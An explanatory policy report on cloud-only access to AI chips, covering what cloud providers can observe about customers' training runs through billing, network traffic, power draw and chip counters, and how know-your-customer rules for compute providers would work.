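# Cloud-only access to AI chips as a means of customer screening and usage oversight

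## What changes when an AI chip is rented instead of sold?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, the largest maker, sells its graphics processing units (GPUs), and buyers install them wherever they like. Google for years did not sell its tensor processing units (TPUs). It kept them in its own data centres and rented outsiders time on them over a network, an arrangement called cloud-only access. People who work on AI policy care about this arrangement because a company that keeps its chips can find out who is using them, see roughly how heavily, and switch them off, which it ordinarily cannot do once it has sold them.

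Some of these powers exist because the chip sits in somebody else's building, and others exist only because nobody can buy the chip. Policy arguments tend to credit them all to "the cloud", but since 2026, when Google began selling TPUs, the first condition has increasingly held without the second.

### Why the chips come in thousands

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which mostly compute by multiplying large grids of numbers. Each of these multiplications consists of many small multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time because they don't depend on each other's results. An accelerator has many simple cores, rather than the few versatile ones in an ordinary processor, and each core applies the same operation to a whole array of numbers in one step. Nvidia originally designed its GPUs for graphics, but they also suit this work. Google designed the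 TPU, and Amazon its Trainium chip, for AI from the start.

Training a model means feeding it enormous quantities of data and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, put the growth in training compute for leading systems at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, more than any model had used up to then. A good chip of that period, sustaining roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them, sharing the work perfectly, would need a little under four months. In practice chips never share work perfectly, so a developer needs more of them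 or more time.

The thousands of chips used to train a large model also need to be close together. Each chip handles a slice of the model or of the data, and the chips have to swap results before any of them can take the next step. This repeats for weeks, and slow links would leave expensive chips idle. Builders therefore mount several chips in each server, wire the servers into a cluster, and put the cluster in one building. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026), customers can join up to 9,216 of Google's Ironwood TPUs into a single pod with 1.77 petabytes of fast shared memory. The AI company Anthropic has a deal for access to a million TPUs through Google's cloud.

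This bulk attracts regulators. Heim and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because nobody can acquire or run tens of thousands of them inconspicuously, a supplier can withhold a physical object far more easily than a data set or an algorithm, and anyone can count operations. They also acknowledge a limit to this approach. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 2023 threshold, and controlling big clusters would not prevent someone from training a dangerous model of that size.

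### The range of arrangements

A large cluster has a high upfront cost, so many developers rent from a compute provider. The term ordinarily means a company that rents out computing power on chips it operates, whether or not it designed them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what such firms could do on a regulator's behalf, extends the term to companies that run big data centres purely for themselves, so that they can't avoid the rules by having no customers. The best-known providers are the large cloud companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips bought from other companies, usually Nvidia.

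The standard terms for cloud services predate the AI boom. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US government's standards institute, sorts these services by how much the customer controls. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets raw processing, storage and networking, and runs whatever software it wants, including its own operating system. Under platform as a service, the provider controls the operating system and the customer supplies only its own applications. Under software as a service, the customer uses the provider's applications. In all three, the provider keeps control of the underlying machines. The definition also says that a cloud service measures what each customer uses, usually in order to charge for it.

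Those three terms don't cover every way AI chips reach users. The table lists the arrangements by how much the supplier keeps, from least to most. "System software" means the operating system and any management layer beneath it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the hardware | Who controls the system software | Who sees the usage bill, and what it counts | Who can cut the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Customer | Customer | Customer alone; the seller has only an invoice for chips | Customer |
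| Owned chips in another firm's building (colocation) | Building operator houses them; customer owns them | Customer | Building operator; floor space and electricity | Building operator or customer |
| Dedicated cluster run by a provider | Provider | Either, depending on the contract | Provider; a whole cluster for a fixed term | Provider |
| Bare-metal rental | Provider | Customer | Provider; machine-hours | Provider |
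| Virtual machines | Provider | Provider runs the lower layer, customer the operating system | Provider; hours of a machine or part of one | Provider |
| Managed training service | Provider | Provider | Provider; chip-hours for each job | Provider |
| Access to a finished model | Model's host, or a cloud it rents from | Model's host | Model's host; text in and text out | Model's host, or its cloud |

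The main change comes after the second row. A company that puts its own accelerators in a colocation building rents space, cooling and electricity, and the building's operator could in principle cut the power. But the operator can't log in to the machines and has no role in allocating work to them, and the chipmaker isn't involved at all. The term "private cloud" obscures this difference, because Mell and Grance use it for any cloud that serves a single organisation, whoever owns the equipment and wherever it is located. A company with a "private cloud" may therefore own all of the chips in it or none.

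From the third row down, someone other than the user runs the hardware. The rows overlap a little, since "dedicated cluster" describes how much one customer has reserved and "bare metal" describes whose software runs on the hardware, and a contract can provide for both. Heim and colleagues treat dedicated, single-tenant infrastructure as the normal setting for very large AI jobs, so customers doing frontier training mostly don't share machines with others.

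How much a provider can observe depends partly on whether it rents out virtual machines or bare metal. Providers normally "virtualise" a server by running a thin layer of their own software, the hypervisor, which presents each customer with what looks like a separate computer. This lets the provider divide one server among several jobs and keeps customers out of its own systems. In a bare-metal rental, the provider removes the hypervisor and hands over the whole physical server, and the customer is responsible for everything that runs on it. Customers who want maximum performance, or who prefer to keep the provider out of the machine, have reason to choose this option. The provider can then no longer observe from inside the machine, which affects how much of a training run it can see. Heim and colleagues point out that it still controls the network, and a cluster whose machines cannot communicate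 cannot train a large model.

In a managed training service, the customer brings a model design and some data, and the provider supplies the rest, including scheduling. In the last row, the customer does not use the chips directly. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Amazon (2026) lists more than a dozen models added to Bedrock since the previous quarter's results. Heim and colleagues exclude services of this kind from their definition of a compute provider. This is sensible, since a customer who can only query a finished model cannot use it to run a training job of its own design. Whoever hosts the model has a different and much closer view of what people do with it, but that kind of oversight concerns access to models rather than chips.

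### What "cloud-only" bundles together

Cloud-only access to a chip combines three separate conditions. The provider keeps physical possession of the chip. The provider and the customer have a continuing service relationship, with an account, a meter and terms of service. Finally, nobody can use the chip any other way.

When Amazon rents out an Nvidia GPU in its data centre, it keeps possession of the chip and an ongoing relationship with the customer. It meters the customer's use and can cut off access. But a customer whom Amazon turns away can try Microsoft or a neocloud, or buy GPUs instead. Nvidia, having sold the chip to Amazon, knows only what Amazon chooses to tell it about the customer.

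Possession of the chips can also be separate from a continuing relationship with the customer. The operator of a colocation building possesses the chips, since they are behind its locked door, but provides no computing service. A chipmaker that sells a cluster with a support contract has a continuing relationship without possession. It can threaten to withhold repairs and updates, which gives it real leverage over the customer, though that leverage works slowly.

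Most of the policy case for "governing through the cloud" depends only on the provider keeping the chips and having an ongoing relationship with the customer. The provider can screen customers, record how many chips they use and cut them off whether it rents out Nvidia GPUs or TPUs. A government that wants cloud companies to check their customers therefore does not need anyone to stop selling chips. Exclusivity makes a refusal effective, because the customer cannot get the chips elsewhere.

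Even this depends on how good the alternatives are. According to SiliconANGLE, the social media company Meta was reported in February 2026 to have agreed to rent TPUs from Google. In the same month, Meta announced deals to buy millions of GPUs from Nvidia and billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Had Google refused, Meta would still have had chips, but fewer or more expensive ones. Exclusivity over one design gives a supplier power over a customer only to the extent that other designs are sold out, unsuitable or legally unavailable to that customer.

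A chip's designer can also lose sole control over who rents it, even if most users still can't buy it. Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, reports that Oracle's cloud will offer Google's TPUs from 2027, and Chen (2026), in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*, describes Google's efforts to interest other cloud companies. A customer rejected by one of these firms could apply to another. Each firm would hold TPUs and deal with its own customers, but none would have the complete view of TPU users that Google had when every TPU was in a Google building.

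Nvidia and AMD sell their AI chips to cloud companies and to anyone else the law allows. Google's TPU was the standard example of a cloud-only accelerator until the second quarter of 2026, when Google first delivered some to customers' own data centres (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026). By October, Meta was among the customers running them (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). Amazon's Trainium is the main cloud-only chip left. In April it was available only through AWS (Slashdot, *Amazon May Sell Trainium AI Chips To Third Parties*, 2026), and Amazon plans to start selling it directly in late 2027 (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*, 2026). Meta built its MTIA accelerator for its own use, so it is neither sold nor rented.

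### One check or many

A company that sells an AI chip can vet the buyer before shipping it, but has no routine occasion to do so afterward. A company that keeps the chip and rents it out deals with the customer when the account opens, when the customer wants more capacity, at every bill, and continuously while the machines are running. At any of these points, it can check who the customer is, look at how much the customer is using, or refuse to continue. Oversight through the cloud relies on these repeated opportunities.

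Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US agency that runs export controls, compare four kinds of control a government can have over sold and rented chips. When a chip is sold, the government can control the first country and the first buyer it goes to, but not later ones. It can't control what anyone does with the chip or reverse its decision later, although it can still punish a diversion it happens to discover. When computing power is rented, the government can exercise all four kinds of control, and the provider can restrict or end access at any stage.

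They are rightly cautious about rented chips. They call control over who uses the chips "possible", provided that somebody verifies identities, and control by country depends on the same checks. A provider that opens accounts for anyone with a working credit card knows hardly more about its customers than a shop does. Control over use is also "possible", but the provider mainly sees how much computing a customer uses. A very large job suggests a frontier model but does not reveal what the model is for.

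Banks call these checks know-your-customer (KYC). The rules require a bank to verify who a customer is and who controls it before handling the customer's money, and to stay alert afterwards. Heim and Egan propose that providers of AI computing do the same for customers whose use exceeds a high threshold. Providers would verify these customers' identities, watch for fraud and evasion, and restrict those who pose a security risk. A chip seller can also do KYC, but it has to get the checks right before the sale, and the buyer may later resell the chips.

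A buyer can also accumulate chips over many small orders. Heim and Egan worry that chips exported this way can end up in one big cluster. They are not much worried about a Chinese organisation using a handful of advanced chips, which would add little to what China already has. A buyer that receives 500 accelerators a month for two years ends up with 12,000, enough for a serious training run, even if no single order looked alarming. A tenant who rents 500 accelerators for the same two years never has more than 500 and has none at the end. The tenant does keep any model it has trained and downloaded, and the provider cannot get that model back by closing the account.

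All of this assumes that one firm has the chips and another does the training, but often the same firm does both. Ghoshal notes that Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either to rent out or for its own work, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that the first priority was what Google itself needs to compete at the frontier. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, it has full possession of the chips and there is no customer to screen. Heim and colleagues note that a provider that is also the developer has every incentive to collude with itself. For that case they turn to older tools, such as whistleblower protections and in-person inspections.

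## How much of a training run can a cloud provider see?

A cloud provider that rents chips to an outside developer can use the bill alone to work out the largest training run the developer could have carried out. If the provider also monitors network traffic and power use, it can usually tell that the job is training and better estimate its size. It still won't know what the model is for or whether it is dangerous.

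Most of what a provider can see is usage metadata, which it records about a job without reading the job's contents. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers already collect account details, billing records and cluster-wide readings, and that some also collect readings from individual machines. Providers typically design their services so that they cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data.

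### The bill

Account records hold names, addresses, card numbers, IP addresses and login times. They help identify the customer, though a customer can fake many of them, and they reveal almost nothing about the computing job. Billing records show which hardware the customer used and for how many hours. These are very hard to falsify, because the provider assigned the machines itself.

The provider also knows which machines share a fast network. A customer that reserves 20,000 accelerators on one such network for three months is probably training a large model. The same number of chips spread over a dozen regions would more likely be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Sorting jobs into training, inference and other work is called workload classification, and Heim and colleagues treat looking at the hardware a customer requests as the simplest way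 to do it.

Chip-hours also allow a rough estimate of how much computing a job used. The formula is:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves, averaged over the whole period. It is always below 100% because chips are idle while they wait for data from memory or results from other chips, and while engineers restart the job after something breaks.

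An Nvidia H100 GPU peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A customer who rents 20,000 of them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, could therefore perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ such operations. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵.

The reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, 10²⁶ operations, lies between those two numbers. This customer would cross it at a utilisation of 65%. A provider that knows only the total of 43.2 million chip-hours therefore cannot tell whether the run crossed the threshold. It could rule this out if, for example, the customer had returned the chips within 58 days, because even perfect utilisation would not have been enough to reach the threshold in that time.

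A provider might reasonably guess that the run stayed below the threshold, since 65% utilisation would be unusually high. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one example. But the guess also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Inflection AI as having trained a large language model in an 8-bit format. If our customer did the same for the whole run, 40% utilisation would give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold, and the bill would be the same.

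The customer may divide the rented chips among several smaller models, or train for one month and then serve users for two. Heim and colleagues call the rented capacity a "compute budget" that the customer can use in any of these ways. The budget sets an upper limit on the size of any single job. To find out how the customer used it, the provider has to monitor the machines while they run.

### Traffic between machines

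Network switches can record each message's time, source, destination and size without recording its contents. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) reconstructed training runs from such records in *LLMPrism*. Their team included researchers from Huawei Cloud, where customers' training jobs were slowing down. Engineers there could see which machines each customer had rented but not which machines were working together.

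The method works because GPUs normally exchange data only with others in the same job. The software examines a minute of traffic and puts any two GPUs that communicate into the same group. Some GPUs exchange data only inside their own server, and this data doesn't pass through the network switches, so the software merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs it found 19 jobs, and the researchers checked the result with the people running those jobs.

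The software then separates two kinds of traffic. Some chips pass intermediate results to the chips that hold the next part of the model, in small messages of constant size. At the end of each training step, chips working on different slices of the data combine their corrections to the model in much larger transfers of varying sizes. The software correctly sorted every pair of communicating chips in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, using one minute of traffic. It could also estimate when each step began and ended, because the large transfers mark the end of a step. In a test on 1,024 GPUs, this timeline was within 0.3% of one recorded by profiling software inside the job.

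This is more than most people would expect a provider to learn without looking inside a machine. But Jiang and colleagues did not fully test workload classification, because the platform was built for training and they did not have to distinguish training jobs from inference. A large inference service would also show up as a group of communicating GPUs, but it would normally lack the heavy exchange at the end of every training step, because inference produces no corrections for the GPUs to share. Heim and colleagues suggest also looking at traffic over the public internet, since a training run sends and receives little, while a service with users does so constantly.

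### Power and chip counters

How well a provider could classify jobs from the behaviour of the chips was still unresolved in 2024, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Heim and colleagues pointed to a classifier that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs with ten different model designs, but they doubted it would do as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of machine. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to the government.

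Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's data-centre B200. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each half-minute of readings as training or not.

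The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Disguised training was harder to catch, especially when the classifier's own training data had no examples of that kind of disguise.

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason why this works. To answer a request, a model processes the text once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, and a customer can't train a model without this extra work.

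A 3% false-alarm rate is high for a provider that monitors continuously. One chip running inference produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them if its errors were spread evenly. A provider would have to wait for a sustained pattern before acting, and should ideally look only at customers with thousands of chips.

The provider also needs readings that the customer has not falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the host machine. But providers often assign a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine, and then only the driver inside that virtual machine can access the GPU, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The provider would then need either another route to the chip or a monitoring program inside the customer's system, where the customer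 might tamper with it.

Measuring power draw is one way a cloud provider could tell whether a chip is training a model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights, because memory speed limits that step.

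Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running and then check the declaration. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a version of this on an H200, using a detector trained only on the current the GPU draws during the declared work, which was inference and idling. The detector raised an alarm at anything else. In a day of testing, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

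That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, a provider watching 20,000 chips separately would get more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. The method also needs a recording of the declared work with no other work mixed in. In one test, when Kimpson mixed 18 five-second windows of training into the 340 windows used to set the alarm level, the detector missed every window of a run that combined training with inference.

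Measuring a whole building's power draw would be a simpler way to detect training. The chips in a large training run pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) adapted a sonar method to track this rhythm as its speed changes. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate, and needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

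However, all of that power data was simulated, and the training run accounted for 90% of the AI computing in the simulated building. In a cloud data centre with many customers, there might be no job that large relative to the rest, and the provider would probably have to meter each customer's racks separately. Any other machinery or software whose power use had a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

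Together, these experiments make it likely that a provider could recognise an ordinary large training run whose owner isn't hiding it. But none of the 2026 studies measured a live cluster of thousands of chips, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight GPUs. Heim and colleagues also warn that the signs of training change as developers adopt new methods and hardware, so a provider would have to keep retraining its classifiers.

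To work out the size of the run, the provider needs the utilisation figure, which is missing from the bill. Nvidia's standard "GPU utilisation" counter is misleading because it gives the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, so it can show 100% while most of the arithmetic units sit idle. Power draw is a better guide, but it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, and the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

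More detailed counters record the arithmetic operations a chip performs. According to figures Rahman and Tajdari cite, Nvidia's full profiling tool adds at least 1,200% to the running time, which makes it too slow for routine use, but lighter monitoring tools report how busy the main arithmetic units are. Even an exact count of operations would give only an upper limit on the training run's computation, because some of the operations may have been for other work.

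### Memory, code and data

A provider that runs the hypervisor can in principle go further and read the customer's memory. Google Cloud already does this for the narrow purpose of detecting malicious software, such as programs that mine cryptocurrency. Its VM Threat Detection service, which is part of the hypervisor, scans customers' virtual machines to protect them from intruders who run up bills on their accounts. The service started as an opt-in feature, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. It is now on by default for organisations with the premium security package, though they can switch it off.

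A similar scanner could look for training by monitoring memory for changes in a model's weights, the internal numbers that change constantly during training and stay fixed during inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this could be feasible within three years. It casts doubt on a simpler method, checking how precise the numbers are, because developers now train with low-precision formats once associated mainly with inference.

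Reading the code and data directly would reveal much more, including the model's design and training data. Heim and colleagues reject this as a routine method of oversight. Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the system running or when legally required, and companies training valuable models would be reluctant to rent on other terms.

### Bare metal and confidential computing

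A customer can remove some of these signals by renting bare metal, which runs without the provider's hypervisor. The provider may still be able to see inside the machine, because most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to restart and repair the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a technician can normally use it to read a GPU's temperature and performance counters.

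Confidential computing also closes that route. It protects code and data while a processor is working on them by keeping them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. On Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, the hardware encrypts everything passing between the GPU and the main processor, and the full confidential mode switches off the performance counters. The management controller can then report only the card's general health. Google also excludes confidential machines from its memory scans.

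The table compares what a provider can observe in each case.

| Signal | Ordinary virtual machine | Bare-metal rental | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size and timing of traffic between machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power drawn by a rack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed chip counters | Depends on whose software runs the chip | Through the management controller, or with the customer's help | No |
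| Contents of memory | Technically possible | No hypervisor to read it | No |

The top three rows matter most for a large training run. On the hardware that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a single confidential virtual machine can have at most eight GPUs. A customer with 20,000 GPUs would need 2,500 such machines, which would exchange results over the provider's network. Encryption would hide the contents of these messages, but the provider could still observe their size, timing and destination at its switches, and Jiang and colleagues used this kind of information. Confidential computing therefore prevents the provider from measuring utilisation well, but the provider can still notice that a large run is under way.

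The sealed areas are getting bigger. Nvidia describes its Rubin platform as the first to extend one across an entire rack. The main Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, though a frontier training run would still fill hundreds of racks. Eleven cloud providers, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Microsoft Azure, are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. Providers therefore may not have access to the chip counters in future.

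### Reinforcement learning and divided jobs

Even a provider that can read every counter may have trouble deciding what to count. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

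The attempts are called rollouts, and generating them is inference. In current systems, one set of software generates the rollouts and another computes the corrections, each with its own copy of the model, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Generating the rollouts takes most of the running time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

Suppose a customer doing reinforcement learning uses three quarters of its chips to generate rollouts and the rest to compute corrections. A classifier that labelled each chip separately might get every chip right and still make the training run look a quarter of its real size. If the provider counted all the chips instead, the usual assumption about utilisation would probably be too high, because a chip producing text one word at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory. The published error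 rates don't help much here, because the undisguised training in Rahman and Tajdari's data was supervised learning and fine-tuning, with no separate category for reinforcement learning.

Network traffic might help a provider distinguish reinforcement learning from serving a model to the public. The chips generating rollouts need the updated model after each training update, so the machines doing the training should regularly send them large transfers. A public service wouldn't need a new copy of its model every few minutes. None of the studies discussed here tested a detector for this pattern.

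The problem is likely to grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as developers improve models' answers by giving them more computing time to respond.

A provider also sees only its own part of a job. A developer might do 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training with one provider and 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning with another, perhaps to stay under a threshold or because the first had no more chips to rent. The total would be over 10²⁶, but neither provider would have recorded a run of that size.

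The second provider might notice a very large file arriving before the job began, since providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the running total. If a customer works for one month at a pace that would reach the threshold in three, the provider has a reason to ask what the customer plans to do next.

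### What metadata cannot show

Training a model to design proteins can produce the same bill, traffic and power curve as training one to write novels. The difference matters legally because the 2023 US order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A hundred H100s running at 40% utilisation would reach that threshold in about a month. Many ordinary businesses rent that much computing power, and the provider could not tell from the metadata that the lower threshold applied.

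A provider cannot tell from metadata whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities or what the tests found. The size of a run is at best a hint of what the model can do. Even reading all the code and data would not fully show this, because developers themselves often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

Confidential computing, which hides much of a customer's work from the provider, may also offer a partial solution. The hardware can produce a signed statement about what ran inside the sealed area. A customer could use this to prove, for example, that it ran a certain safety test and got a certain result, without revealing the model. When Heim and colleagues reviewed these techniques in 2024, nobody had fully validated them in commercial use. Work on proving facts about training was at an even earlier stage, and one proposed method for verifying a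 model's training data still required the customer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

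## What would know-your-customer rules require of a cloud provider?

Know-your-customer rules would require a cloud provider to check a customer's account records, find out who owns the company that signed the contract, and tell the government some of what it learns. Without these checks, a provider can measure a training run fairly well and still not know who is behind it, because a customer can fake the account records. The US Commerce Department proposed such rules in January 2024 but appears never to have finalized them.

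### What a bank does

American banks do know-your-customer checks under the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress strengthened in 2001 with the PATRIOT Act. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists the banks' duties and proposes adapting them for cloud computing.

Suppose a new import business wants to open a bank account. The bank first identifies the business by asking for its name, address and registration details, then verifies these against documents or public registers. Next it looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. US rules count anyone who has at least a 25% stake or exercises substantial control. Criminals often hide behind shell companies, which are registered but do no real business, so a bank that checked only the company's own papers would miss them.

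The bank then rates the customer's risk. A local dentist gets the basic checks, while an importer that handles a lot of cash and has owners in a sanctioned country gets a closer look, called enhanced due diligence. While the account is open, the bank watches for payments that don't fit the business. It reports suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports and enforces the rules.

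### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt ordinary cloud customers and apply only above a threshold of training compute. They suggest setting the threshold at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. Only a handful of models had used that much compute at the time, and GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer on that scale could afford to comply.

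Training compute was then doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest runs of 2026 would use 8 to 64 times as much compute as those of 2023, and a fixed threshold would cover far more developers than Egan and Heim intended. They want the government and industry to review the threshold regularly.

Providers would convert the chip-hours they already bill for into operations. They would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it before passing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of chips has to request them in advance and usually negotiates with a sales team, and because most customers are either far below the threshold or well above it.

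Near the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also need dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The customer would have to describe in general terms what the computing is for, and the provider would later check whether the pattern of use matched that description.

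Most of this would stay in the provider's files. Providers would report only customers who fit a "high-risk" profile that the government had defined in advance. The profile might include companies on a sanctions list, companies with unclear funding, and anyone asking for much more computing power than the leading models need. Egan and Heim also want providers to compare customer lists, so that nobody can stay under the threshold by renting from several of them. US antitrust law might restrict these comparisons. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

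Egan and Heim prefer to regulate rental because, unlike with a sale, a government can limit how much computing a customer gets and change the limit later without recalling any hardware. A July 2023 bill in Congress would have banned Chinese customers from renting controlled chips. Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban because they think it would take business from American providers and push China to build up its own supply. They would instead require a licence to rent above-threshold computing to anyone on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

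### The Commerce Department's version

The official proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), grew out of concern about foreign hackers who rent American servers briefly, launch an attack, and move to new servers before investigators can trace them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, to write rules requiring infrastructure providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for the rules to cover large training runs and foreign resellers as well.

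Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, note that legal scholars had already criticized heavy use of these powers, and suggest that the cloud rules could revive that criticism. US sanctions rest on the same law, so a court defeat for the cloud rules could weaken the sanctions system too.

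The identity checks apply however little computing power a customer rents, because a hacker needs very little. They cover free trials, bare-metal rental, managed services and proxy services that pass on internet traffic. They would not cover a customer who only queries a finished model, because a service is covered only if customers can run software of their own choosing on it.

Each provider would write its own customer identification programme. The provider would ask every new customer for a name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would use these to work out which customers and beneficial owners were foreign, and verify their identities before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The programme would also have to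 cover failed verification, including when to refuse an account, allow limited use under closer monitoring, or close the account. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last in use, and would certify the programme to the Department every year.

Much cloud capacity passes through resellers, which rent it from a large provider and rent it out again. The proposal treats an American reseller as a provider with the same duties. A foreign reseller is harder for the Department to reach, so the American provider would have to police it. The provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran an identification programme of the same standard, and would have ten days to give the Department a copy of a reseller's programme on request. If there were evidence that a reseller was neglecting the checks, the provider would have to start closing the reseller's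 account, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

The rules would not treat foreign subsidiaries of American providers as US providers, an exclusion several companies had requested. A subsidiary that owned and rented out machines abroad might therefore not have to check its customers.

**Training reports.** A provider would have to report any deal that results, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in hacking. The Department left the technical threshold to later notices, though Biden's order had set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity and owners, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have to describe how the customer protects the finished model's weights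 and any relevant security breaches in the past four years.

The duty depends on "knowledge", which includes being aware that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A provider that chose not to look at its own billing records would therefore have a poor defence. The duty falls on the firm doing the computing, not on the owner of the building that houses its chips. If an American company trains a model for a foreign client on its machines in a colocation centre, the company has to report.

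A provider could gain an exemption from the identification rules by running an approved programme against abuse of its service. The programme would need a list of warning signs, a way of detecting and responding to them, and oversight by senior management. When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Commerce Secretary would consider whether the provider cooperates with police and shares threat information with other firms. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

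The Secretary could also ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person or a whole country with a record of hacking through American clouds.

The table compares the three sets of checks.

| Step | US banks | Egan and Heim's scheme | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Every customer | Customers near or above the compute threshold | Every customer, however small |
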